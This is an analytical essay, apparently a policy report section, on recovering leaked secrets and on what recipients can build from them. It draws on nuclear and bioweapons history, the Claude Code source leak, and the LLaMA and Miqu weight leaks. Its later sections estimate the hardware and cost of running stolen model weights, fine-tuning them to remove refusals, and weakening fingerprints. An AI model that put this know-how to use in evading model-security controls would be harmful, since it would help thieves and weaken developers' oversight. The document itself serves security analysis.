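The Tinner case shows how many copies can escape a search of ordinary homes and offices. A single set may be even harder to find if its owner deliberately hides it. Mahdi Obeidi led Iraq's effort to build gas centrifuges for enriching uranium. In the early 1990s he packed programme documents and some key centrifuge parts into a drum and buried it in his garden in Baghdad. He later said the regime had ordered him to do so.

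UN and IAEA inspectors worked in Iraq from 1991 until 1998 and returned for several months before the 2003 invasion. They had wide powers to enter sites, demand papers and question scientists. They uncovered and dismantled much of the nuclear programme, but they did not find the drum. Obeidi led American officials to it in June 2003 and told the story in a memoir, *The Bomb in My Garden*.

The hoard survived for more than a decade partly because nobody used it. Inspectors can notice a team building centrifuges, because it has to buy metal, rent workshops and pay staff, while a drum buried under a flower bed involves no such activity. The find was not evidence of a working programme, since Iraq's had largely collapsed after 1991. Obeidi's case is known only because he came forward, so it reveals little about how many other people hid material, or for how long.

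### The Claude Code leak

A company that has published a secret by accident can see many of the copies, but there are too many to remove. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic released an update to Claude Code, its programming tool, that included the original source code along with the finished program. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) puts the exposure at about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said the release had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

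The leaked code was for the harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions and lets it use other programs. The leak did not include model weights, so nobody could run Claude from these files, but a competitor could study how the harness worked and improve its own product. This was the second such accident. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in February 2025, and Anthropic took that code down as well.

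Copies soon appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code and can copy, or "fork", a whole repository to their own account. Anthropic used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law that lets a copyright holder ask a host to remove copies without first going to court. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that GitHub then disabled about 8,100 repositories, many of them legitimate forks of a repository that Anthropic itself had made public. The title refers to 8,100 notices, but the figure is more likely the number of repositories, because one notice can cover many. According to GitHub, 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories in 2025.

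Within hours Anthropic narrowed its request to one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub restored the others, which made up almost 99 per cent of what it had disabled. Officials in Bern had made the opposite error and searched too narrowly. A broad search catches more copies, but it also affects people who have done nothing wrong, and they complain. The notice to GitHub also had no effect on mirrors on other sites or on files that people had already saved.

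The rewrites were even harder to deal with. Overnight, the Korean developer Sigrid Jin used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to rebuild the core of the program in another language, Python. He published the result as Claw-Code. About 100,000 GitHub users bookmarked it, and it was still online a month later. Claw-Code's developers say that independent audits found none of Anthropic's code in it, but no court has tested whether it infringes Anthropic's copyright. Anthropic's claim is also weaker because, by one report, Claude Code had written about 90 per cent of its own source, and American copyright law does not protect work without a human author.

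Before AI programming tools, a team might have needed weeks to rewrite a program of this size, and the owner could have used that time to go after the direct copies. With these tools, Jin rewrote it in a night. A developer whose code leaks should now assume that the ideas will be available in rewritten code before it can take legal action.

Model weights have also leaked publicly. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked hosting sites to remove the files, but users kept sharing them. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model leaked by an employee of an early customer. He made no serious attempt to get it back, and suggested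 that the uploader might credit the company. Both leaks apparently came from people with authorised access rather than from a break-in at the developer.

### Deletion orders, inspections and sworn statements

When a company learns that a former employee or a competitor has its files, it can ask a court to order that the files be returned and deleted. Courts rely mainly on forensic inspection and sworn statements to check compliance.

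A forensic examiner copies the contents of a laptop or phone and searches the copy. She can find known files by their hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single character changes the hash, so this search misses a document that someone has edited or a weight file that someone has compressed. To find those, she has to look for similar content. She can also read the device's records, which may show that someone attached an external drive or uploaded a folder to an online account. These records can be more useful than the files because they lead to places nobody has searched yet.

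A forensic examiner's findings cover only the devices and accounts she was given, so she could miss a second laptop that left no trace on them.

The lawsuit *xAI v. Li* shows how a court can deal with this uncertainty. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had accepted a job at OpenAI and then copied confidential files about xAI's Grok models before leaving. In September a federal judge in California issued a temporary order without deciding whether the allegations were true. The order required Li to hand over his devices and access to his online accounts for inspection, and barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI in the meantime. Unlike the inspection, the work ban limited what he could do with anything he remembered or any copy the examiners missed.

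A sworn statement covers places that no examiner can reach, because the signer vouches for everything he controls. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the company behind a photo-storage app, to delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent, and to confirm the deletion in writing under penalty of perjury. The threat of prosecution gives the signer a reason to search properly and tell the truth, and if a copy appears later, the statement makes it easier to punish him.

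But an honest person can sign a false certificate. In the summer of 2008, a Swiss official could have sworn in good faith that the authorities had destroyed every copy of the Tinner files in their possession, and been wrong. A large company may also not know about all of its backups. Perjury adds little risk for someone who already faces prison for the theft, and an American or Swiss court has little power over a foreign intelligence service. Certificates are most useful with recipients that have assets and a reputation to lose and want to stay in business in the court's country.

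### Recognising a stolen model, and making one forget

A developer may be able to recognise its model when someone else uses it. In one fingerprinting method, the developer trains the model before any theft to answer each of several secret prompts with an odd reply that other models would be very unlikely to give. If a suspicious service appears later, the developer sends it the prompts and checks the replies.

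Suppose there are ten prompts, and an unrelated model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the odd reply to each. If these coincidences are independent, the probability that an unrelated model matches three or more of the ten is about one in eight million. Three matches would therefore be strong evidence that the service is running the developer's model or something built from it.

That evidence could persuade a court to close the service or a cloud company to cut it off, but it would not recover the stolen file. The developer can get the evidence only by sending its secret prompts to the model, which it can't do if a foreign ministry runs the stolen weights on its own computers and shows the answers only to its staff. A skilled holder may also weaken the fingerprint by training the model further.

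A developer can also mark each customer's copy differently, so that it can trace a leaked file to the customer who received it. Mensch said the leaked Mistral model carried a watermark. Such a mark helps a company decide whom to blame and whom to trust with the next model, but only after the file has leaked.

Unlearning removes particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model without retraining it from the beginning. A developer might use it to make a model worse at giving advice on dangerous viruses, but a copy stolen earlier would still give the same advice. Unlearning before a theft is more useful because the thief gets the weaker model, although someone who holds the weights may be able to train the ability back in. A court could also order a recipient to make its own model unlearn stolen material, or to delete the model, as the Federal Trade Commission required of Everalbum. The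 court would then have to find out whether the recipient had obeyed and whether an older version remained on another disk.

### Many public copies or one secret holder

The number of copies matters more than the skill of the searchers. Suppose investigators have a 95 per cent chance of finding any given copy, a generous assumption, and that finding one does not help them find the next. With ten copies, their chance of finding them all is about 60 per cent, and with a hundred it is below 1 per cent. Once a file has spread as widely as LLaMA or the Claude Code source, the developer at least knows it is out and can plan for that. It does better to spend money replacing what it lost than chasing the last copies.

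Investigators have a real chance of finding every copy if there is a single, secretive recipient, since there may be only two or three. But it is hard for them to know when they have found them all. Suppose they think a firm is equally likely to have a hidden copy or not, and that their search would find such a copy four times out of five. If they find nothing, the probability of a hidden copy falls from a half to one in six. A second search of the same offices will hardly lower it further, because a copy the first search missed is probably somewhere the investigators don't know about.

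Other kinds of evidence can lower it. The developer's own logs may show how often someone downloaded the file, the recipient's invoices may show what storage it bought, and an employee may be willing to talk. The Swiss therefore lost important evidence when they destroyed the Tinners' business papers along with the weapon plans. Investigators checking whether they have found everything need records of who dealt with whom long after they stop needing the secret itself.

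A recipient can also decide to cooperate. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003, and the following month it handed the United States the weapon plans it had bought from the Khan network. The IAEA sealed them and kept the right to consult them for its investigation. This is about as clean a recovery as the nuclear cases offer, and it depended on Libya's government wanting good relations with its former opponents more than it wanted the plans. Even then, Libya could hand over only the set it had, and the suppliers may have kept the originals.

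## What recipients of weapons secrets could build without the original experts

A copy that survives a search is dangerous only if its holder can use it. Weapons programmes offer some evidence on whether holders can, because recipients have started from very different positions. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union had stolen plans for the American atomic bomb but had none of the people who drew them up, while Britain had some of those people but had lost access to the American laboratory.

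### Four years from stolen plans to a Soviet bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked at Los Alamos as part of the British team and passed what he learned to Soviet intelligence. In June 1945 he supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, a month before the American test that confirmed it would work.

Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who ran the Soviet project, had been reading intelligence reports since late 1942, but he could not tell most of his colleagues about them. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway says that many of the scientists believed another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and that Kurchatov gained a reputation for scientific intuition that rested partly on stolen papers. His staff could not cite the secret results, so they had to do the work again.

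The few who saw the papers also had reason to doubt them. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project, had suspected that earlier reports from Britain were a trap. Rudolf Peierls, who had worked at Los Alamos, notes in his New York Review of Books review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* that Yulii Khariton and his weapon design team checked everything in Fuchs's description because they could not be sure it was reliable. They could question Fuchs only through couriers, which was a poor substitute for working beside him.

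The papers still helped the Soviet team, which learned from them about a property of plutonium that it could not have measured because it had no plutonium yet. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy the American design because their superiors wanted a bomb quickly.

But even with the papers, the Soviet Union had to find uranium and build factories. In August 1945 its leaders did not know where they would get enough ore. Official figures for 1951 show more than 600,000 people working on the project in some way. About 200,000 were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mostly in East Germany, and over 100,000 were prospecting and mining at home. More than 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 in the laboratories and plants. Engineers had to close the first plutonium reactor for a year because of technical problems. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb for 1947,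 but the test took place on 29 August 1949.

That was four years after Stalin made the bomb his highest priority. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article for the CIA's journal, points out that the Manhattan Project had taken slightly less time. He concludes that Soviet engineers had to reinvent the practical skills the Americans had already developed. The comparison is suggestive, but the plans may still have saved time. The war had killed some 26 million Soviet citizens and wrecked much of the country's industry, so without the plans the Soviet Union might well have taken much longer than its richer rival.

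### How much time the spies saved

To work out how much time the intelligence saved, historians have to estimate when the Soviet Union would have built a bomb without it. The US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded in *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) that spies had brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least eighteen months. According to Time's *Worse Than Murder*, the committee judged that Fuchs had done more damage than any other spy in history. Holloway wrote in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence, which implies that it saved roughly two to three years. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) summarises his view more loosely, as months or even years saved. An unsigned post on the military history blog Weapons and Warfare suggests one to two years.

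American forecasts from the time give a larger figure for the time that spying saved, but they are a poor basis for estimating it. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts a 1946 estimate that put the first Soviet bomb around 1951. The physicist Arthur Compton said in 1948 that he wouldn't be surprised if it took until 1970. In July 1948 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, and it repeated this in a report dated 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. Treating the CIA's date as the natural one would credit the spies with almost four years, but much of that gap exists because the forecasters did not know how many people Stalin had assigned to the project or how much uranium his geologists would find.

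A stolen design brings the first test forward only if the design would otherwise have been the last thing to be ready. The Soviet plutonium reactor started up in June 1948, and the test followed fourteen months later. Suppose there was enough plutonium by the middle of 1949. If Khariton's team would have needed until the middle of 1950 to finish its own design, the stolen one saved a year. If the team would have finished by the spring of 1949, the stolen design saved no time, although advice on how to produce plutonium might have. Kurchatov wrote to a senior official that the intelligence let his scientists "bypass many very labor-intensive phases" of the problem, but not all of those phases would necessarily have delayed the test.

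A lucky find of uranium may have helped the Soviet project as much as some of the espionage did. In 1945 a Soviet team found about a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. According to Khariton, Kurchatov thought the find had saved the Soviets a year in building their first experimental reactor.

The hydrogen bomb offers a rough comparison, because the Soviet team had little useful help from spies in building it. Fuchs had reported on a meeting about it before he left Los Alamos, but the ideas he passed on were misleading, and Holloway found no evidence of later leaks. When a second Soviet group checked the calculations for the first design, it found that the design would not work. Andrei Sakharov then proposed a different one, which the team tested in August 1953, and it tested a much more powerful weapon in November 1955. By then the scientists had already built an atomic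 bomb and had the factories they needed, so they were far better placed than in 1945. Even so, their success supports Holloway's view that they could have built the first atomic bomb on their own, though more slowly.

### Britain's veterans of Los Alamos

About two dozen members of Britain's wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos. They included William Penney, who later led the British weapon design, and Fuchs, who advised Penney's team until his arrest in 1950. After the US Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, their American colleagues could no longer help them. The Americans had also kept the mission away from their plutonium plants, so its members came home with experience of designing the weapon but not of making the plutonium for it.

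British ministers decided to build a bomb in January 1947, and Penney's team tested one off north-west Australia on 3 October 1952, five years and nine months later. The Soviet Union, using stolen papers, took only four years, but it had a far larger workforce, while Britain was short of money, steel and skilled labour. The dates alone therefore don't show that stolen papers are more useful than experienced people. The British veterans knew a good deal about how to build a bomb, but their knowledge could not bring the reactors into operation any sooner. The first plutonium reactor did not start up until late 1950, and the plutonium was ready only months before the test.

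The British also had to do new design work. Dennis notes that the Americans had finished assembling their wartime weapon in flight. The British found this difficult and feared that their own version might arm itself, so they developed a slightly different device. A recipient with different aircraft, factories or safety rules has to change what it copies, and whoever makes the changes must understand why the original was designed as it was.

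### A second American laboratory fails twice

In 1952 the United States came close to running a controlled test of what new designers could build from written records, when it set up a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. The designers there had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two test devices failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing.

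Dennis treats this as evidence that good scientists with all the documents still lacked the necessary skill. But the new laboratory had deliberately tried designs and materials unlike those of Los Alamos, so the documents covered only part of the task, and an experienced team might have failed too. The Soviet Union and Britain stayed close to a design that had already worked, and both succeeded on their first attempt. This suggests that a leaked design may be valuable mainly because its owner has tested it. An original design can also work the first time, as France's did in 1960, but its designers are less sure beforehand that it will.

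### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, Livermore began an experiment to find out how far a few physicists could get toward a bomb without any secrets. Officials used "Nth country" for whichever state would be next to get the bomb. The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of the three had worked on nuclear weapons before.

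The National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington, has published the surviving documents. Under the rules, the three had to design a weapon that a small nation could build in small numbers and that would affect its foreign relations. They could consult only open literature, and the laboratory gave them unclassified computing and technical support. They communicated with the supervising committee in writing so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression.

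The experiment was supposed to last a year but took three, with about three person-years of work. The physicists could have finished sooner with the simpler type of bomb used at Hiroshima. They chose the more difficult type partly because it had more potential for later development and partly because they found the problem more appealing. The laboratory's reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results than an appealing problem. By the end of 1966 the team had a design so detailed that, by one account, a machine shop could have made the parts. After their last briefing, James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer, told them that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

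Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes that a country's real obstacle was getting plutonium or enriched uranium, not know-how. The historian Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, thinks such readings go too far. Censors removed most of the report, but in the parts that remain, two Livermore reviewers dispute some of the team's figures and call its confidence in the expected yield unwarranted. Frank's remark became public decades later, from Dobson's memory, and "order of magnitude" could cover a wide range. Wellerstein says there is no evidence that the design succeeded, though he does not claim it failed.

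Other documents in the National Security Archive's collection count somewhat against him. Soon after the experiment, Frank called it a success in briefings to officials, and a State Department notice described the result as a workable design. Neither explains the standard the design had met. The laboratory never built the device, so the only test was a calculation.

Wellerstein and Nautilus would probably agree that a design leaves most of the work undone. In its own report, the team estimated that a typical plutonium complex would cost $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. Workers would then have to make the parts and assemble them without a fatal accident. The physicists also had help that few governments could have offered. Whenever they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and weapon designers they never met calculated the result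 and sent it back. A real team would have had to build the apparatus, run the test and decide whether to believe the result, and much of the tacit skill in weapons work comes from doing this. Frank ranked the physicists in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates, and doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same.

Frank told officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to transfer. The experiment supports him, since three people could produce a plausible design from a library in a few years. If a design takes about that much work, a state that steals one saves the work of a small team and gains some assurance that the design works. It still has to find the hundreds or thousands of people who do everything else.

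Pakistan may have received more than that. According to press reports that Dennis treats with caution, China gave it blueprints in 1982 and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. Dennis thinks the gift did little to speed up Pakistan's programme, because its engineers still had to learn how to build the weapon. This is weak evidence, since outsiders do not know how long the programme would have taken without the gift.

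### Biological weapons

Biological weapons need far less industry than nuclear ones, but Kathleen Vogel, who studies science and technology at Cornell University, argued in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2013) that files and a few trained people are not enough to make them. She thought intelligence analysts paid too much attention to things they could count, such as published papers, samples and equipment, and neglected tacit knowledge and the long troubleshooting it takes to get a stable product. Even well-funded pharmaceutical companies have struggled to put new biological discoveries to use.

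At a 2012 workshop in London that Vogel helped to organise, Gerald Epstein, an American homeland security official, described the view that biotechnology is spreading quickly and becoming easier, so that hostile groups will soon be able to use it. The sociologist Paul Martin drew on case studies, some covering twenty to thirty years, and found that successful innovations in biotechnology had typically taken 35 years to become useful. Vogel sides with Martin but concedes that his cases were commercial. Unlike a new medicine, a weapon does not have to be safe, profitable or acceptable to regulators, so it would probably take less than 35 years.

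Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University who interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists for her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), and Vogel have both studied the Soviet anthrax programme. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than sixty people. In the early 1980s the authorities gave the job of producing an anthrax weapon to a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The plant had the written procedures and experienced staff from the military sites where the work had begun, but its weapon did not pass its tests until about 1987. The staff had to adapt the procedures to different equipment and a larger scale.

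This was close to the best case for a transfer. The sender and the recipient worked for the same government and spoke the same language, and the experts came along to help. An outsider with a stolen copy of the procedures would have had none of these advantages. But the delay also had causes other than tacit knowledge. The plant was still under construction in the early years, and its managers wanted to make the weapon more potent as well as produce more of it. Soviet secrecy also slowed the work by separating people who needed to talk to one another. Much of the account depends on the memories of former staff, some of whom had reason to stress the difficulty of their work.

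Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, had university graduates and, by common estimates, hundreds of millions of dollars in assets, but no one who had worked in a weapons programme. Seiichi Endo, who led its biological work, had done graduate research at Kyoto University. In the early 1990s the cult tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax and released what it produced in and around Tokyo several times, with no known deaths. The anthrax turned out to be a strain used to vaccinate animals.

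Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes much of the failure to how the cult organised the work. Its leaders gave jobs to loyal followers, demanded quick results and told teams little about one another, so people had little chance to notice and correct mistakes. Vogel likewise thinks a degree in biology falls short of the skill needed to make a weapon work.

The cult did better with chemistry than with biology. It made enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for the Center for a New American Security study *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) and concluded that chemical weapons are probably easier for such groups than biological ones. The comparison is useful because the same leaders and money backed both efforts, though the cult's chemists may simply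 have been better than its biologists. But the cult's large sarin factory never produced the agent on the scale its leaders wanted.

Aum had no leaked documents from a state programme, so its record shows what a group with money and university-educated members can achieve without such documents. We can't tell from that record how much a good set of documents would have helped.

### Centrifuges built by small teams

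The strongest evidence against the importance of tacit knowledge comes from gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied centrifuge programmes in twenty countries for *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). Most developed simple centrifuges with small teams, modest workshops and little or no foreign help. Kemp concludes that export controls cannot keep this technology from a determined state, and that governments should pay more attention to why states want the bomb. His finding matters because centrifuges can produce fissile material, which Nautilus describes as the real obstacle.

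Stolen plans may even have slowed Pakistan down. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan took centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European enrichment company, and brought them to Pakistan. The political scientist Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan needed six years to complete its design, compared with an average of two for simple home-grown centrifuges. Urenco had already abandoned the design. The plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or dimensions. Pakistan dropped its own plan for a simpler centrifuge in favour of the stolen one and had to change the rest of its enrichment plans to match. Khan's later customers had the same difficulties.

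The six-year and two-year figures are for different tasks, since the stolen machine was more ambitious. Pakistan also had less industry to draw on than several countries in Kemp's sample, such as Japan and the Netherlands. Still, a recipient that copies something beyond its abilities can lose years it might have spent on something it could understand.

Kemp's cases show that people can quickly acquire the tacit skill needed to build centrifuges. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes how Iranian engineers had the parts and the instructions, but many of their machines tore themselves apart. The engineers lost a number of centrifuges, and probably some weeks, before they found that technicians had been assembling the parts with bare hands and that traces of sweat had thrown the machines off balance.

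The time a recipient needs to acquire missing skills depends heavily on how quickly and easily it can find its own mistakes. A centrifuge that fails usually does so in the workshop, where an engineer can examine the wreckage and try again. Teams that make biological weapons may wait much longer to discover a problem, and may not know which step caused it. A full nuclear test uses up scarce material and is hard to hide. The time also depends on how many different skills have to work together. A simple centrifuge takes a small group of mechanical engineers, whereas the Soviet bomb needed miners, chemists, reactor builders and explosives specialists, any of whom could hold up the rest.

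On this reading, Kemp refutes the broad claim that documents are useless without the people who wrote them. He does not refute MacKenzie and Spinardi, whose argument about uninventing the bomb concerns weapon design rather than uranium centrifuges. Running thousands of centrifuges together for months also poses manufacturing and management problems beyond those of building one that works.

The barrier can also fall over time. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA. When it was new, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built most of that skill into a machine, and users now need only some training to operate it. Leaked instructions that baffle their holder today may be much easier to follow once suppliers sell standard equipment that performs the difficult steps.

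### Learning the skills somewhere else

A recipient that never hires the original experts may still find good teachers elsewhere. Carrigan found that states that built nuclear weapons, or came close, almost always relied on their own citizens and rarely recruited foreigners for important work. They sent young scientists abroad to train, often in civilian laboratories, and then brought them home.

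South Africa is her main example. In the 1960s it sent graduates overseas for training, some of them under Atoms for Peace, an American programme that spread civil nuclear technology. Waldo Stumpf, who later headed the country's Atomic Energy Board, worked on a reactor programme in Karlsruhe, Germany. Five heads of South African laboratories trained at the Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The trainees mostly learned peaceful technology, but this gave them much of the practical skill that a weapons programme needs.

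A developer may be wrong to conclude that its stolen documents are safe because the recipient employs none of its former staff. The recipient's own staff may have learned most of what they need at an ordinary university or company, and the documents may fill the last few gaps. This helps explain how Kemp's small teams could move so fast, because a country with good mechanical engineers already has some of the skills it needs.

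### Why the cases are hard to compare

In the nuclear cases, the recipients who had more to start with did not always succeed sooner. Livermore had every document and the resources of the richest country in the world, yet its first two tests failed. Britain had veterans but took nearly six years, longer than the four the Soviet Union took with papers. Stalin had told Kurchatov to spare no expense and could send prisoners to build reactors, so it would be easy to credit the leak with speed that came from this effort.

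States that seek outside help may also be the ones least able to use it. Montgomery cites a count of at least fourteen transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002, and says their success was limited. This could mean that documents and equipment are worth little without experts. But research he draws on also finds that personal dictatorships, apart from military ones, pursue the bomb more often than other governments but succeed less often, because they run complex projects badly. If such governments receive a large share of the help, the low success rate is as much evidence of poor management as of missing skill.

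Sweden, Switzerland, Japan and several other countries looked into nuclear weapons but never built them, apparently in large part because they lacked a strong enough reason to continue. Counting these cases as technical failures would overstate the technical barrier.

The surviving records are uneven too. A successful programme ends in a test that other countries can detect, and its scientists later write memoirs and give interviews. Officials have good reason to keep quiet about a programme that failed, and a small group that gives up may leave nothing for a historian to find. Aum's failures became well known only because the police arrested its members after the subway attack and researchers could question them in prison. Other groups may have failed in the same way without anyone noticing. If so, the known cases make recipients look more capable than they usually are.

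## What a recipient can do with stolen AI weights and methods

After Klaus Fuchs described the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and train thousands of people before it could test one. Someone who steals a model's weights can skip most of the equivalent work, because the developer has already done it.

### A copy that is ready to run

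To make a model, a developer collects an enormous amount of text and other data, then runs thousands of chips for weeks or months while a training program gradually adjusts the weights. Using the resulting weight file takes far less effort. An operator loads the weights into the memory of some chips, and software combines them with the user's text to predict one token (a word or part of a word) after another until the answer is complete. The operator doesn't have to know why the weights have the values they do or how many experiments failed along the way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what the thief gains as "immediate, deployable capability".

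Adapting the model is also much cheaper than making it. To improve its answers about one industry, or to stop it from refusing certain requests, a holder can train it further on a small set of examples. Some methods leave nearly all the original weights unchanged and train only a small added set, which reduces the memory and computing power needed.

The developer can't limit, monitor or withdraw a stolen copy on someone else's machines, as is also true of a published model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites security analyses by AI companies as evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. Companies can produce such analyses partly because they can see what customers ask their models to do. They can't see what someone asks a stolen copy, so potential victims may get no warning before an attack.

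### The machines a large model needs

The leading closed developers do not publish the size of their models, so the best available guide to running them is what the largest open-weight models require. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and the cloud company Hyperstack measured the download at about 1,561 gigabytes. For each token, Kimi K3 uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", or sections of the model. This greatly reduces the arithmetic, but the chips must still hold all the experts in memory because the next token may need different ones.

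vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes the hardware. The vLLM team maintains a free program for running models on servers. It found that Kimi K3 barely fits on one machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, and that an operator with the older B200 needs at least 16. Eight B200s have 1,536 gigabytes of memory between them, according to the cloud company Spheron, which is slightly less than the file alone takes up.

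Even a single user needs this much hardware. With 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, the team measured 118 tokens a second for one user. The speed rose to 370 when a small helper model predicted several tokens ahead and Kimi K3 checked the predictions. Both are far faster than anyone can read. For many users, the team tested one arrangement of 24 chips, in which 8 process the incoming text and 16 generate the answers.

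DeepSeek V4 Pro is smaller, with 1.6 trillion weights, and fits on one machine with eight chips. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* includes a benchmark that sends such a machine between 4 and 512 requests at once. So a holder who can afford to run the model for himself can also run it for a large team, or run hundreds of copies of a task at once. At 512 requests per machine, a public service that had to answer a million requests at once would need about 2,000 machines, or 16,000 chips, and more if its customers expected quick replies.

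In November 2026 Spheron charged $38.40 an hour for an eight-chip machine that can hold DeepSeek V4 Pro, or about $28,000 for a month of continuous use. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 older H100 chips at $64 an hour, or about $46,000 a month. Both prices come from companies that want to rent out their machines, and Hyperstack tested the model in a single run, which showed that it would start and answer but not how well it would handle weeks of heavy use. Still, organised criminals could afford these prices. RAND assumes a leading criminal group can spend $1 million on one operation, enough to rent Spheron's machine for about three years.

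A stolen model could be more expensive to run than Moonshot's and DeepSeek's models, which store most of their weights compactly, at about half a byte each. At two bytes per weight, a model the size of Kimi K3 would take up 5,600 gigabytes. A skilled recipient could compress it, but its answers would probably get somewhat worse.

### Unfamiliar software

The vLLM team had to write new code for each way Kimi K3's design differs from that of most language models. An ordinary model keeps a record of the conversation that grows with every token, while most of Kimi K3's layers keep a fixed-size summary and overwrite it as they go. The team therefore had to redesign the part of its program that saves and reuses text the model has already processed. The team also had to reproduce the exact markers Kimi K3 uses to identify where a question ends or a tool's output begins.

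The team had help with all this. Moonshot had described the architecture and released some of its own fast code. Bunea (2026) notes in *Kimi K3*, a guide for the hosting company Northflank, that vLLM added support for the unusual layers when the weights were released. Someone who steals a model with a secret architecture can't ask its designers for help or wait for volunteers to fix the bugs.

*How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, a discussion on LessWrong, considers a thief who has only a list of named weights. One participant guessed that getting the model to work would take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the developer had used. He noted that getting Google's open model Gemma to work properly had taken a fair amount of effort, even though its developers had published a paper and a faulty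 version of the code. But he thought a theft of weights alone was unrealistic, because a thief who could reach them could probably take important parts of the code as well. Another participant agreed and said that the architecture would not be too hard to work out with that code.

Much of vLLM's work on Kimi K3 was also optional. One improvement shortened the delay before users got their answers by 6 per cent and another by about 10 per cent. Those gains matter to a company with thousands of customers but hardly at all to someone running the model for their own use. Getting the model running is also quick once suitable software exists. Hyperstack's chips were not on vLLM's list for Kimi K3, but the day after the release, the company had its copy answering questions eleven minutes after starting the software. A developer with an unusual architecture therefore has good reason to guard the code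 that runs its models as closely as the weights.

### A model that stops improving

A thief gets the model as it was on the day of the theft, while the developer keeps improving it. DeepSeek first published V4 Pro as a preview and replaced it with an official version in August 2026. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well a model carries out tasks on a computer's command line, the preview scored 72.1 and the official version 87.9. On DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, the score rose from 12.8 to 62.7. Someone who had stolen the preview before its release would soon have had a much weaker model than anyone who downloaded the official version for free.

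The official version kept the preview's structure, so much of the gain probably came from further training. A recipient with good training methods might have achieved part of that gain starting from the stolen file. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly improve through techniques that developers apply after initial training, which suggests old weights are more useful to someone who also has new methods.

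The weights alone are not enough to train a better successor. The file does not include the training data, the training code or the results of failed experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. For example, an engineer can see how large the layers are, but learn much less about how the developer chose and filtered its data. The recipient can also train another model on the stolen model's answers, without being bound by the limits a developer places on customers. This works well for making a smaller, cheaper model with many of the same abilities, but it is less likely to produce one that is better than the original. To build a better model, the recipient needs its own research, stolen methods, or a model good enough to do part of the research.

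### How insights leak and what they are worth

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, whose study RAND published in July 2026, name four properties that affect how easily an insight leaks. One is complexity, meaning how much information the insight contains. A prompting trick fits into a few sentences that one person can memorise, while a custom training system may need tens of thousands of lines of code. A thief has to copy files to get the whole system, and may get only part of it.

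Access is the number of people who need the insight for their work. A small research team may be able to keep a new idea to itself, but once the company uses the idea, engineers and operations staff have to know about it too. Medium is where the insight exists, often in several places. Securing the code does little good if slides that explain it are on a shared drive.

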